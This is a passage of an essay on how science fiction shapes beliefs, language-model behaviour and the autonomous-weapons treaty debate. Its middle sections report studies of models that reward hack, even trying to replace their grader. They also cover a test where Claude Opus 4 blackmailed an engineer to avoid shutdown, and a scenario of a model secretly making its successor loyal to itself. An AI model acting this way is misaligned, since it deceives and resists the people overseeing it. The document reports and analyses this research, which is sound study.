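Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the care robot, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their own lives better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first step rests on random assignment. The others are correlations, and a student who likes gadgets might score high on all three measures regardless of the film. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of the robot may also put people off, which would explain why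 the total effect was so small. They also acknowledge that a film in which the robot is dangerous might give a different result.

An experiment by David Rapp and colleagues bears on the charge of generalizing from fictional evidence. They put statements about the real world into stories and then gave readers a general knowledge quiz. Readers used the stories to answer the questions, but less so when the story was fantastic than when it had an ordinary setting. If this holds for science fiction in general, a drone thriller set in the present day is more likely than a space opera to mislead its readers about the facts.

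These experiments measured approval, understanding or willingness. None measured how likely people thought a future event was, so they provide little direct evidence for the good-story bias that Bostrom described.

### What viewers expect

Surveys have asked how likely people think fictional technologies are, but they can't show cause and effect. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered questions about two technologies that exist only in fiction, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and other factors. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was about 0.8 points higher among the most frequent viewers than among the least frequent. Viewers who felt more immersed in the stories thought both technologies slightly more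 likely to arrive. Each additional point of immersion was associated with an increase in perceived likelihood of 0.09 points for mind uploading and 0.16 for making planets habitable, with immersion and likelihood both measured from 0 to 3.

Other surveys have linked science fiction viewing to support for AI and gene editing. These results can be reconciled with Young and Carpenter's, because a person can consistently look forward to gene therapy and dread autonomous weapons. The surveys are evidence against the idea that science fiction simply makes its audience afraid of technology.

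Interviews can show how people use films when they talk about the future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. None was studying science or engineering, and 45 didn't like science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected.

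The bad futures were vivid and often came from films. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, and one just said, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare or more security. The students usually didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real. Interviews with sixty students in one city can't show how common any of this is, and asking about science fiction prompts people to mention it. Still, the interviews suggest that films may influence which futures people can describe more than which ones they consider likely. That would matter in a public debate, because people may not bring up a danger they can't picture.

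There is still little research on how stories affect readers and language models. Bode et al. (2024) write in *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what people in different countries think of it.

### Testing people in an imaginary future

Novelists imagine both a technology and how people respond to it, but researchers can imagine the technology and observe how real people respond. Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon call this "science fiction science" in a 2025 Nature article. Researchers simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet or that few people have used, using anything from a written description to a virtual world. They randomly assign participants to different versions of the technology and measure what they say and do.

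The same three researchers had already done similar work on driverless cars. In online surveys in 2015, with a total of 1,928 American participants, they described situations in which a car must kill either its passengers or pedestrians. In one survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers, and they were less willing to buy a driverless car at all if the government required it to sacrifice them. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a rule meant to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths by keeping people in their old cars.

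A novelist could have thought of that twist, but the surveys measure how common the attitudes behind it are. This part of the claim about the mechanism therefore no longer depends on an author's word.

The answers were about an imaginary purchase, however, and nobody had to buy a car or ride in one. People's attitudes may also change by the time a technology arrives, partly because their neighbours already have it. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon think that doubts like these have kept experimental scientists away from such work. They discuss limiting it to certain kinds of technology and making the simulations more immersive. Even a perfect simulation would show only how people behave once they have the technology. For example, a simulation of the hijacked delivery drones could show whether volunteers run indoors, but not whether anyone will steal the signing key.

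### Training a model on stories about bad AI

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining. In post-training, its developer then teaches it to act as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes novels and film reviews in which an AI turns on its makers, as well as many articles warning that a real one might. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the worry that a model might learn from such text that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave, and then, being an AI system, misbehave too. One remedy would be to filter out the "AI doom" text, though this might make the model less capable.

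In the best test so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For a second, they removed most discussion of AI by filtering for a list of terms, which took out about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in dangerous situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

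Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In one question, based on a passage from "AI 2027", the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before post-training.

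| Text about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good AI added | 9 | 6 |

The extra documents about bad AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six points, and didn't raise it at all in situations they hadn't covered. The documents about good AI had a far larger effect, which extended to those other situations too. After post-training, the model trained on documents about good AI still did much better than the one trained on ordinary text, with 9 per cent misaligned answers against 34 when both had instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of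 bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train out. The harm did last when they added documents about bad AI only towards the end of pretraining.

This experiment tested text about AI in general, including fiction. The filter removed news and safety research along with stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall from 45 to 31 per cent was due to removing stories. The added documents were also a mix of research papers, news articles and passages of science fiction. Tice and colleagues then tried fiction by itself. They added thousands of stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these helped much less than the documents written about particular dangerous situations. They suggest that most of a novel is scenery and plot, and that a small model may be unable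 to apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to the very different situations an AI faces.

There are other reasons for caution. The models are far weaker than the ones people use, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, not on taking actions. Each version cost so much to train that Tice and colleagues made only one of each, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The filtered model, trained with text about AI removed, also scored worse than the ordinary one on personality-test traits such as manipulativeness, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

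An experiment at Anthropic shows that a model can learn bad behaviour from a description, without seeing an example. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. They wrote documents saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, often does this, and trained several models on them. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent of responses, while documents saying that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. One of the other models showed no increase, and nobody knows why. Realistic post-training removed the most serious effects, such as attempts to replace the program that grades the model's work, and left only slight effects elsewhere. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they used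 an unusually large amount of text on a single subject.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in an invented situation where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so in that test.

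In a longer technical post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain what they think went wrong. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test it was acting on its own with tools. Because its training hadn't covered this situation, the model treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They say it "most likely learned" what to expect of an AI from science fiction. Ars Technica reported this under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

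They have two pieces of evidence. First, in a similar test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it was then playing a different character. Second, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent when they trained the model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories in which an AI behaves well. A model wrote the stories, and none of them were about blackmail.

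But a remedy that works doesn't show what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a model without the science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. They also found a remedy that didn't involve stories about AI. When they trained the model on conversations in which it gives a user careful advice about an ethical problem, its average rate of bad behaviour in three such tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1. The science fiction explanation is plausible, but "most likely" is too strong for this evidence. Readers of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post on LessWrong, also objected that Anthropic added its documents after pretraining rather than during it, and that it tested whether the improvement lasted through further harmlessness training, but not through training that makes models more capable.

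Anthropic's results also conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that stories about admirable AIs did little good. This may be because Anthropic's models are much more capable than theirs, and perhaps better at drawing a general lesson from a story. Anthropic's stories also illustrated a particular set of principles, which may have helped.

### Models also learn from human characters

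Language models can pick up harmful behaviour from stories about people as well as stories about AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories, none featuring an AI, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the adviser, still sounding friendly, starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play the user in ordinary conversations with the trained model about subjects such as medicine and home repairs. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. Models trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1 per cent of the time.

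Another set of stories never mentioned the behaviour. A character gives good advice about spreadsheets, but her fingers pause over the keys as though the air had thickened. After training on such stories, a different model became less likely to choose spreadsheet work.

The models also learned more from characters who resembled them. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. If this holds generally, a story about a kindly family doctor who turns on ungrateful patients could do more harm than *The Terminator*, whose robot doesn't resemble a polite assistant. The researchers didn't test that comparison. Their stories had little plot and came in a concentrated batch after the rest of the training, so we can't infer how much one novel matters among billions of pages.

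Language models trained on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this happens because bad training releases an evil character that fiction put inside every model. The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones instructed to act evil, and the two kinds behaved differently. How badly the specially trained models behaved depended on what was in their training examples, which a general evil character wouldn't explain.

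### Stories that help cause what they describe

If stories can influence what a machine does, a machine behaving like one in a story is much weaker evidence that the author understood something about machines.

Suppose an old novel describes a computer that threatens its engineer to avoid being switched off, and a real model then does the same in a test. The novelist's admirers say he recognized that an AI with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If no model had been trained on such a novel, the test would be good evidence for their claim. To use invented numbers, suppose a model would make the threat 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false. The likelihood ratio would then be 8, and somebody who had given the claim a 20 per cent chance should raise that to 67 per cent.

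But suppose that models copy what they read. The novel and the test would still agree perfectly, but much of that agreement may come from copying. The threat is now fairly likely even if the claim is false, say 60 per cent, against 90 per cent if it is true. The ratio falls to 1.5, so the same person should raise their estimate only from 20 per cent to 27 per cent.

A model that learned to make threats from stories is no less dangerous than one that learned to make them some other way. If it sends an engineer's secrets to his wife, the harm to him is the same. But the cause affects how to fix the problem. If the threats come from stories, better training text may be enough. If they come from pursuing a goal, even a model trained only on stories about virtuous computers may start making threats once it is good enough at pursuing goals.

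To separate the two, researchers need models trained without the stories. Tice and colleagues made a start by training a model on filtered text. It gave misaligned answers 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, so at most about a third of the ordinary model's misaligned answers in those situations depended on the text that the filter removed. The rest don't show that the novelists were right, because a small model will sometimes pick the wrong answer by accident when a question is too hard for it.

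The same problem is much older than language models. If Germany had taken its submarine campaign from "Danger!", as some Germans claimed, Conan Doyle would deserve less credit for predicting it, because he would have supplied the plan himself. Lists of inventions that appeared first in science fiction have this weakness too. Appel and colleagues say fiction might bring about a technology by inspiring the engineers who build it or by making the public more willing to accept it. They cite virtual reality researchers who took some of their questions from novels, but say most of the evidence for such influence is anecdotal. Scenarios can also affect markets. Share prices fell in 2026 after Citrini Research published one about AI and the economy.

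The difficulty will get worse for predictions about AI, because the models can read the predictions. "AI 2027" describes a machine that secretly designs its successor to be loyal to it. If a real model is ever caught doing that, "AI 2027" will seem to have been right about the part of its scenario that nobody has yet been able to check. To score the prediction fairly, someone would have to find out whether the model had read "AI 2027", and whether a model that hadn't read it would do the same.

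## How the label is used in the debate over autonomous weapons

Young and Carpenter found in an experiment that the words "killer robots" hardly change people's opinions, but an experiment can't show who brings science fiction into a real political argument, or why. For her 2016 study of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed the campaign's main events.

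### Who brings up the films

Carpenter thought opponents of a ban who complained about the campaigners' film images were mostly blaming the wrong people. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), written as she was starting this research, she said the media and independent bloggers did most of the "sci-fi framing". She gave no count, so this is only an informed observer's impression. Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You* describes how journalists do it. Some add a joke about machines exterminating their creators to an ordinary story about robots, and others seriously announce that killer robots are coming to get you.

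The campaigners were partly responsible for the association with science fiction, since they called their campaign "Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter's study also cites "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", which Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published in 2014.

Carpenter's blog post is about a satirical science fiction video that Tom Malinowski posted on the legal blog Lawfare in January 2013. Malinowski worked for Human Rights Watch, which led the campaign against autonomous weapons, but he made the video independently. He was arguing with several legal scholars about whether governments and manufacturers should have to show that the risk to the public was small, as he believed, or campaigners should have to show that it was unacceptably large, as the scholars believed. A video could not settle that dispute, and Carpenter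 wondered what purpose this one served.

Political scientists had already listed ways popular culture can affect politics. It can fill the gap when officials know nothing about a subject, supply background knowledge, make a policy more appealing through a metaphor, or make a political idea seem natural. Carpenter couldn't see how a researcher would tell the last three apart. She suggested that a silly reference can also act as a "lubricant", making an ugly argument less tense and reminding people who disagree about matters of life and death that they like the same films.

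If she is right, many references to science fiction in these meetings aren't claims about the weapons, so it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence or as fallacies. But people can also use such references to shut down discussion, as an AI researcher found when he took a film to the United Nations.

### "Slaughterbots"

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, addressed them as an expert in 2015. Russell (2022) recalls that estimates of when autonomous weapons would be feasible varied widely. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said the weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". His colleagues in robotics said eighteen months at most. Britain's Ministry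 of Defence said some degree of autonomy was probably already achievable in some situations.

Russell sided with the roboticists because every component already existed. Small quadcopters could fly in formation through narrow windows, and the software in self-driving cars could track people. A weapon is also easier to design in one respect than a self-driving car, which must not make mistakes. An army may be satisfied with a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time, and can send three if that isn't reliable enough.

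Russell hoped to persuade governments by appealing to their own interests. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and a few people could launch them all at once because nobody would have to steer each one. Russell concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969 because he was convinced that such weapons would make America less secure, and Russell thought the same reasoning should work again. His argument made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

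The press kept illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator. Russell thought these pictures misled people by making autonomous weapons look like science fiction and by suggesting that the danger was a computer that became conscious and hated humanity. He decided to make a film to replace that image. He told Crowder (2017) that he wrote a one-page outline, little of which survived, and that the production company came up with the idea of a sales presentation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, paid for the film.

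In "Slaughterbots", the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognizes a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and students in several countries. The film was first shown at the Geneva talks in November 2017, and millions of people watched it online. Pictures from it began to replace pictures of the Terminator in news stories.

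Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. He takes this as a sign of how far the technology had come, though the production company's skill may also explain it. By his account, the Russian ambassador asked him angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

The ambassador at least gave a reason that people could check, and it was close to what the campaigners had been saying two years earlier. But it was already out of date for autonomous weapons in general. That year, a Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, a drone whose current version is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. Russell says that Kargus attacked retreating soldiers autonomously in Libya in 2020, and quotes a United Nations report that the soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged".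 That wording could also describe drones controlled by an operator watching a screen, so it doesn't establish whether the drones were choosing their own targets.

### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, made the best-known criticism of the film. In his IEEE Spectrum article, whose opening appears on his think tank's website as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote, "It's very much science fiction," and called the film good propaganda but a miserable argument.

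Scharre didn't stop there, which is why his use of the label is much fairer than the ambassador's. He agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four other things that he said must be true for the film's future to arrive:

1. Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
2. There are no effective defences against them.
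3. Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these "questionable, at best," and some of them fanciful. He accepted the film's possibility claim but attacked its mechanism claim. Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, largely agreed with Scharre but said that slaughterbots were *not* science fiction. Marks concluded that America should develop such technology faster to counter it. So someone can reject the "science fiction" label without supporting a ban.

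Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints at length. They called it an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" that a small number of people could launch an essentially unlimited number of weapons. That claim is too strong because, although autonomy removes the need for a pilot for each drone, somebody still has to buy the drones, store them, and get them near the victims and past any defences. Their answers on the separate assumptions are better.

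Scharre's final piece in the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), is unusually friendly. He said he wanted only to show readers where the disagreement lay, not to argue. He wrote that people who agree about what engineers can build may still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and on how institutions react. No laboratory test could have settled the matter in 2018, but nearly nine years of events have provided some evidence.

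### How the assumptions look in late 2026

Russell and his colleagues pointed out that an American company was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small drone for killing people, and selling it with a launcher that fires several. The drone needed a radio link to an operator, and they expected production to rise dramatically once one operator could send thousands. Russia and Ukraine now build small attack drones by the million, even though human pilots still steer most of them.

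Scharre's version of the assumption also requires governments to use the drones as weapons of mass destruction, and no government has done that. However, in 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had been hunting civilians in the Kherson region of Ukraine, manually choosing whom to attack.

Software also chooses targets in some cases, though people disagree about how much. In August 2026 the New York Times reported that an autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants autonomous weapons banned, discussed the case in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He said that someone fired the drone towards a petrol station, and it recognized the propane tanks and flew at them. He wasn't sure it counted as fully autonomous, because people had decided to attack gas tanks and had picked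 the petrol station. He also pointed out that the ability isn't new. The Harpy, an older Israeli weapon, circles until somebody switches on an air defence radar and then crashes into it. He thought the new elements were the civilian deaths and the Russians' use of a widely available Nvidia chip, which meant other people could copy the drone.

A character in the film says that people can't defend themselves. Scharre called this a farce, because the American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, fry, hack or ensnare small drones, and because chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He has turned out to be right about the chicken wire, since soldiers in Ukraine now hang nets over whole stretches of road.

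But Russell and his colleagues had asked about cheap defences for a wide area, and a net protects only what is under it. They compared the problem to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. After nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 per cent effective. By the end of August 1944, however, British gunners were shooting down most of the German flying bombs that came within range. The two examples suggest that defenders may catch up, but many people may die before they do.

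Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports that 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi Arabia's advanced air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's oil output. Improving a defence such as jamming can also give an army more reason to let drones decide for themselves, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian engineers have responded by building drones that, once a person has picked a target, keep chasing it even if the link is lost.

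Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade drones away from terrorists, but that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell and his colleagues replied that mass-produced drones would probably cost less than a Kalashnikov rifle, and that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of them on the black market. At $1,000 each, the entire budget would have bought two million, assuming Islamic State could find sellers.

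The Saudi attack suggests a simpler route. The Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who claimed it, get weapons from Iran. A government that secures its arsenal may still give some of its weapons to a group it supports. The Nvidia chip in the Russian drone also shows that some important components were never in the arsenal. This assumption looks stronger than it did in 2017.

In his final reply, Scharre mentioned two attacks from the previous few weeks, one with 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker. He predicted more such attacks, with more drones and more autonomy, but doubted that non-state groups would reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction".

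That forecast has held up well so far. The Saudi attack was larger and far more destructive, but Scientific American says that its drones were probably not fully autonomous, because they didn't communicate with one another to pick their own targets. No terrorist group is known to have carried out an attack like those in the film. This record is weaker evidence about the next nine years, because for most of the past nine no such group could have bought the drones in the film.

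The film's scenario depends on all four assumptions, so their probabilities have to be multiplied, which Tversky and Kahneman's students didn't do. If each assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented number, like the others below), the chance that all four are true is about 6 per cent, which supports Scharre's scepticism.

However, the film shows only one route to a drone massacre. An attack by a group that builds its own drones doesn't depend on the first or third assumption. If the group has a 50 per cent chance of facing no effective defence, and then a 10 per cent chance of managing a large attack with homemade equipment, this route has a 5 per cent chance. A government could also use the drones itself, without terrorists. If the first two assumptions each have a 50 per cent chance, and there is then a 20 per cent chance that a government would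 commit such a massacre, this route also has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one massacre is between 6 and 16 per cent, depending on how much the routes overlap.

All three depend on the lack of an effective defence. If the chance of having no such defence fell from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the total would be at most 1.6 per cent. Whether anyone can protect a whole city cheaply therefore matters more than whether terrorists can get military drones.

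### Defining the weapons out of existence

Governments can dismiss a warning as science fiction without using the term. In 2017 Britain's military doctrine, since withdrawn, described fully autonomous weapons as machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide what to do without depending on human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry, Watts quotes the passage and objects that it set a technical standard that may be unattainable. By this definition, neither the Harpy nor the drone that hit the petrol station is an autonomous weapon, because neither understands intent.

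A strict definition like this allows the following argument:

1. An autonomous weapon is a machine that understands what its commander wants and decides for itself how to achieve it.
2. No such machine exists.
3. It is too early to make rules about weapons that don't exist.
4. So it is too early to make rules about autonomous weapons.

The conclusion follows only for the machines described in the argument's first line. Most people who ask for rules are worried about weapons that select targets using sensors and software. The argument doesn't cover those weapons, but anyone who hears its last line without the first will think it does.

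The third line is doubtful. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in war. In 2017, Egypt reminded the Geneva talks that governments had adopted that ban without first agreeing on a definition.

No government set out the whole argument in those four lines, but several came close. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported on the November 2017 talks for a disarmament newsletter. France and Italy said autonomous weapons were purely a matter of future technology, and France and Germany called a ban premature. Israel cited the weapons' "futuristic nature" as a reason to go slowly. Britain said it was too early for a ban because countries had not yet defined the weapons, while Israel said it was also too early to define them. Acheson pointed out that these two positions together make progress impossible, since the talks work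 by consensus.

According to Defense One (2017), Russia said at the same talks that the main problem was the "lack of working samples". A few months later, in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" because no such weapons were operating. It also argued that existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy should not count as lethal autonomous weapons, and rejected a definition based on identifying targets and deciding to strike them because that would include weapons armies already have. If existing weapons are always excluded, nobody could ever produce a working sample.

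China used a narrow definition for the opposite purpose. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban, a few days after submitting a paper that, as Lawfare reports, defined the weapons very narrowly. A later version of the definition, in a working paper published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), lists five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes that a weapon must have all five before China would prohibit it. A country that accepted such a ban would give up very little, because no general would want a weapon like that. Even Sheckley's watchbirds would have been allowed at first, because their makers could switch them off at the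 weekly checkup.

The governments had some good reasons for caution. A definition that includes every weapon that selects a target covers many weapons. Sparrow points out that a modern anti-tank mine can tell a tank from a tractor, and says it is hard to get too worried about that. Russia argued that automated guidance can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. If a broad definition led to a ban on mines that don't detonate under tractors, it might do harm. These are reasons to exempt particular weapons or regulate them differently, but they don't show that autonomous weapons are imaginary.

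Britain's strict definition also helped the ministry at home, by making it easy to keep a promise that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, another submission to the Lords, Enemark observes that the definition seems to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, and he says this is presumably what the ministry had in mind when it made the promise.

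Critics got the wording changed. The ministry admitted in 2017 that other countries defined the weapons differently, according to *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* by Article 36, a British organization that campaigns for limits on weapons. The following year a Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and asked the government to change it within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The government later dropped the phrase about understanding intent. Article 36 calls that phrase "sci-fi-esque", so in this case the campaigners were the ones complaining about science fiction.

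Britain didn't replace it with a better definition. In a Lords debate in April 2024, a peer complained that the government still had no operational definition (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The ministry feared that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and could hinder international talks. According to Computer Weekly, the government also said it didn't need one because the laws of war already covered the weapons.

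Defining the banned weapons by physical measurements would leave diplomats less room to argue about whether a drone understands its commander. Russell describes a meeting in late 2019 at Max Tegmark's house in Boston, where supporters and opponents of a ban considered prohibiting only autonomous weapons below a certain size and explosive load. There is a precedent from 1868, when Russian diplomats arranged a ban on exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. A similar rule would outlaw the drones in "Slaughterbots" but still allow autonomous submarines. Russell considers this better than nothing, but he fears it would lead people to accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

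### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. Campaigners had hoped that the November 2026 conference would start negotiations on a treaty, but it didn't. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

According to Magnus Løvold, who wants binding rules, a clear majority began the last week of the conference in favour of negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been proposed as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, the delegates were considering a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument. At about two in the morning, the text still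 contained "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

A group of government experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this "a significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots slightly overstates its own count in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, since JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 members.

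In JURIST's account, neither of the main opponents argued that the weapons were imaginary. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia said that the existing laws of war already governed autonomous weapons. In 2016, Stop Killer Robots reported that Russia had called formal talks "premature". In a later paper to the convention's members, Russia said that existing law applied fully and didn't need adapting (Russian Federation, 2024).

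Such an argument doesn't depend on whether the weapons exist, so supporters of a treaty can't refute it by pointing out, correctly, that killer robots have appeared on the battlefield and are no longer science fiction. They have to answer it with cases that existing law handles badly. Most governments at the conference thought there were some, because the people who wrote the laws of war did not have machines in mind when they required commanders to tell soldiers from civilians.

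Supporters of a treaty may now take the matter to the United Nations General Assembly, where one country can't block a decision. Russell expected this move in 2022. In 1996, the Assembly adopted the treaty banning nuclear tests after a body that worked by consensus had failed to agree on it. But Russia and the United States would not have to join a treaty they had voted against.

### Rebels, accidents and obedient machines

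Some people who take autonomous weapons seriously have the opposite complaint about science fiction. They think films make people worry about machines that rebel and distract them from machines that fail in ordinary ways or do exactly as they are told.

Scharre, for instance, worries about speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares war to share trading, in which programs act within milliseconds and people can't intervene. Trading programs have caused "flash crashes", sudden collapses in prices that nobody intended. He asks whether two countries' autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war" by reacting to each other faster than any officer could follow. This could happen even if the weapons on both sides followed their instructions. It is still a mechanism claim with no precedent in war, and the comparison is imperfect because a stock exchange can suspend trading and even cancel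 some trades afterwards, but nobody can do that for two armies. This difference would make a flash war more damaging, but it doesn't make one more likely.

A more ordinary failure happened during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time to decide, accepted the system's identification and fired, killing both men in the aircraft. Russell leaves antimissile systems out of his argument because they target missiles, not people. The incident shows that this distinction depends on the system identifying its target correctly, and that having a person approve each shot doesn't help much if that person has no time or means to check.

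"Slaughterbots" does not depict such accidents. Its drones never miss or misidentify anyone, and the danger comes entirely from the people who send them. Russell intended this, because he had come to think that the early campaign made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents, such as a robot shooting a child who is holding a toy gun. Governments could reply that better software would make such accidents rarer. Breaking Defense (2019) reports the same view. Russell was less worried by robotic tanks, which cost millions of dollars each, than by cheap drones that an enemy could smuggle into a capital. His film drew attention away from the Terminator, but also away from accidents, which had already killed people, and towards a danger that nobody has yet seen.

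Nobody has measured how much films distract people. Human Rights Watch was writing about children with toy guns in 2013, when The Terminator was nearly thirty years old, so the film evidently hadn't stopped campaigners from thinking about accidents. The distraction may be greater for people who want a reason not to worry. According to Acheson, the American delegation said at the 2017 talks that uncontrollable machines were not a realistic issue for the convention. That was reasonable as a response to The Terminator, but it didn't address failures like that of the Patriot battery, which was under its crew's control the whole time.

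## How the label is used in the debate over advanced AI

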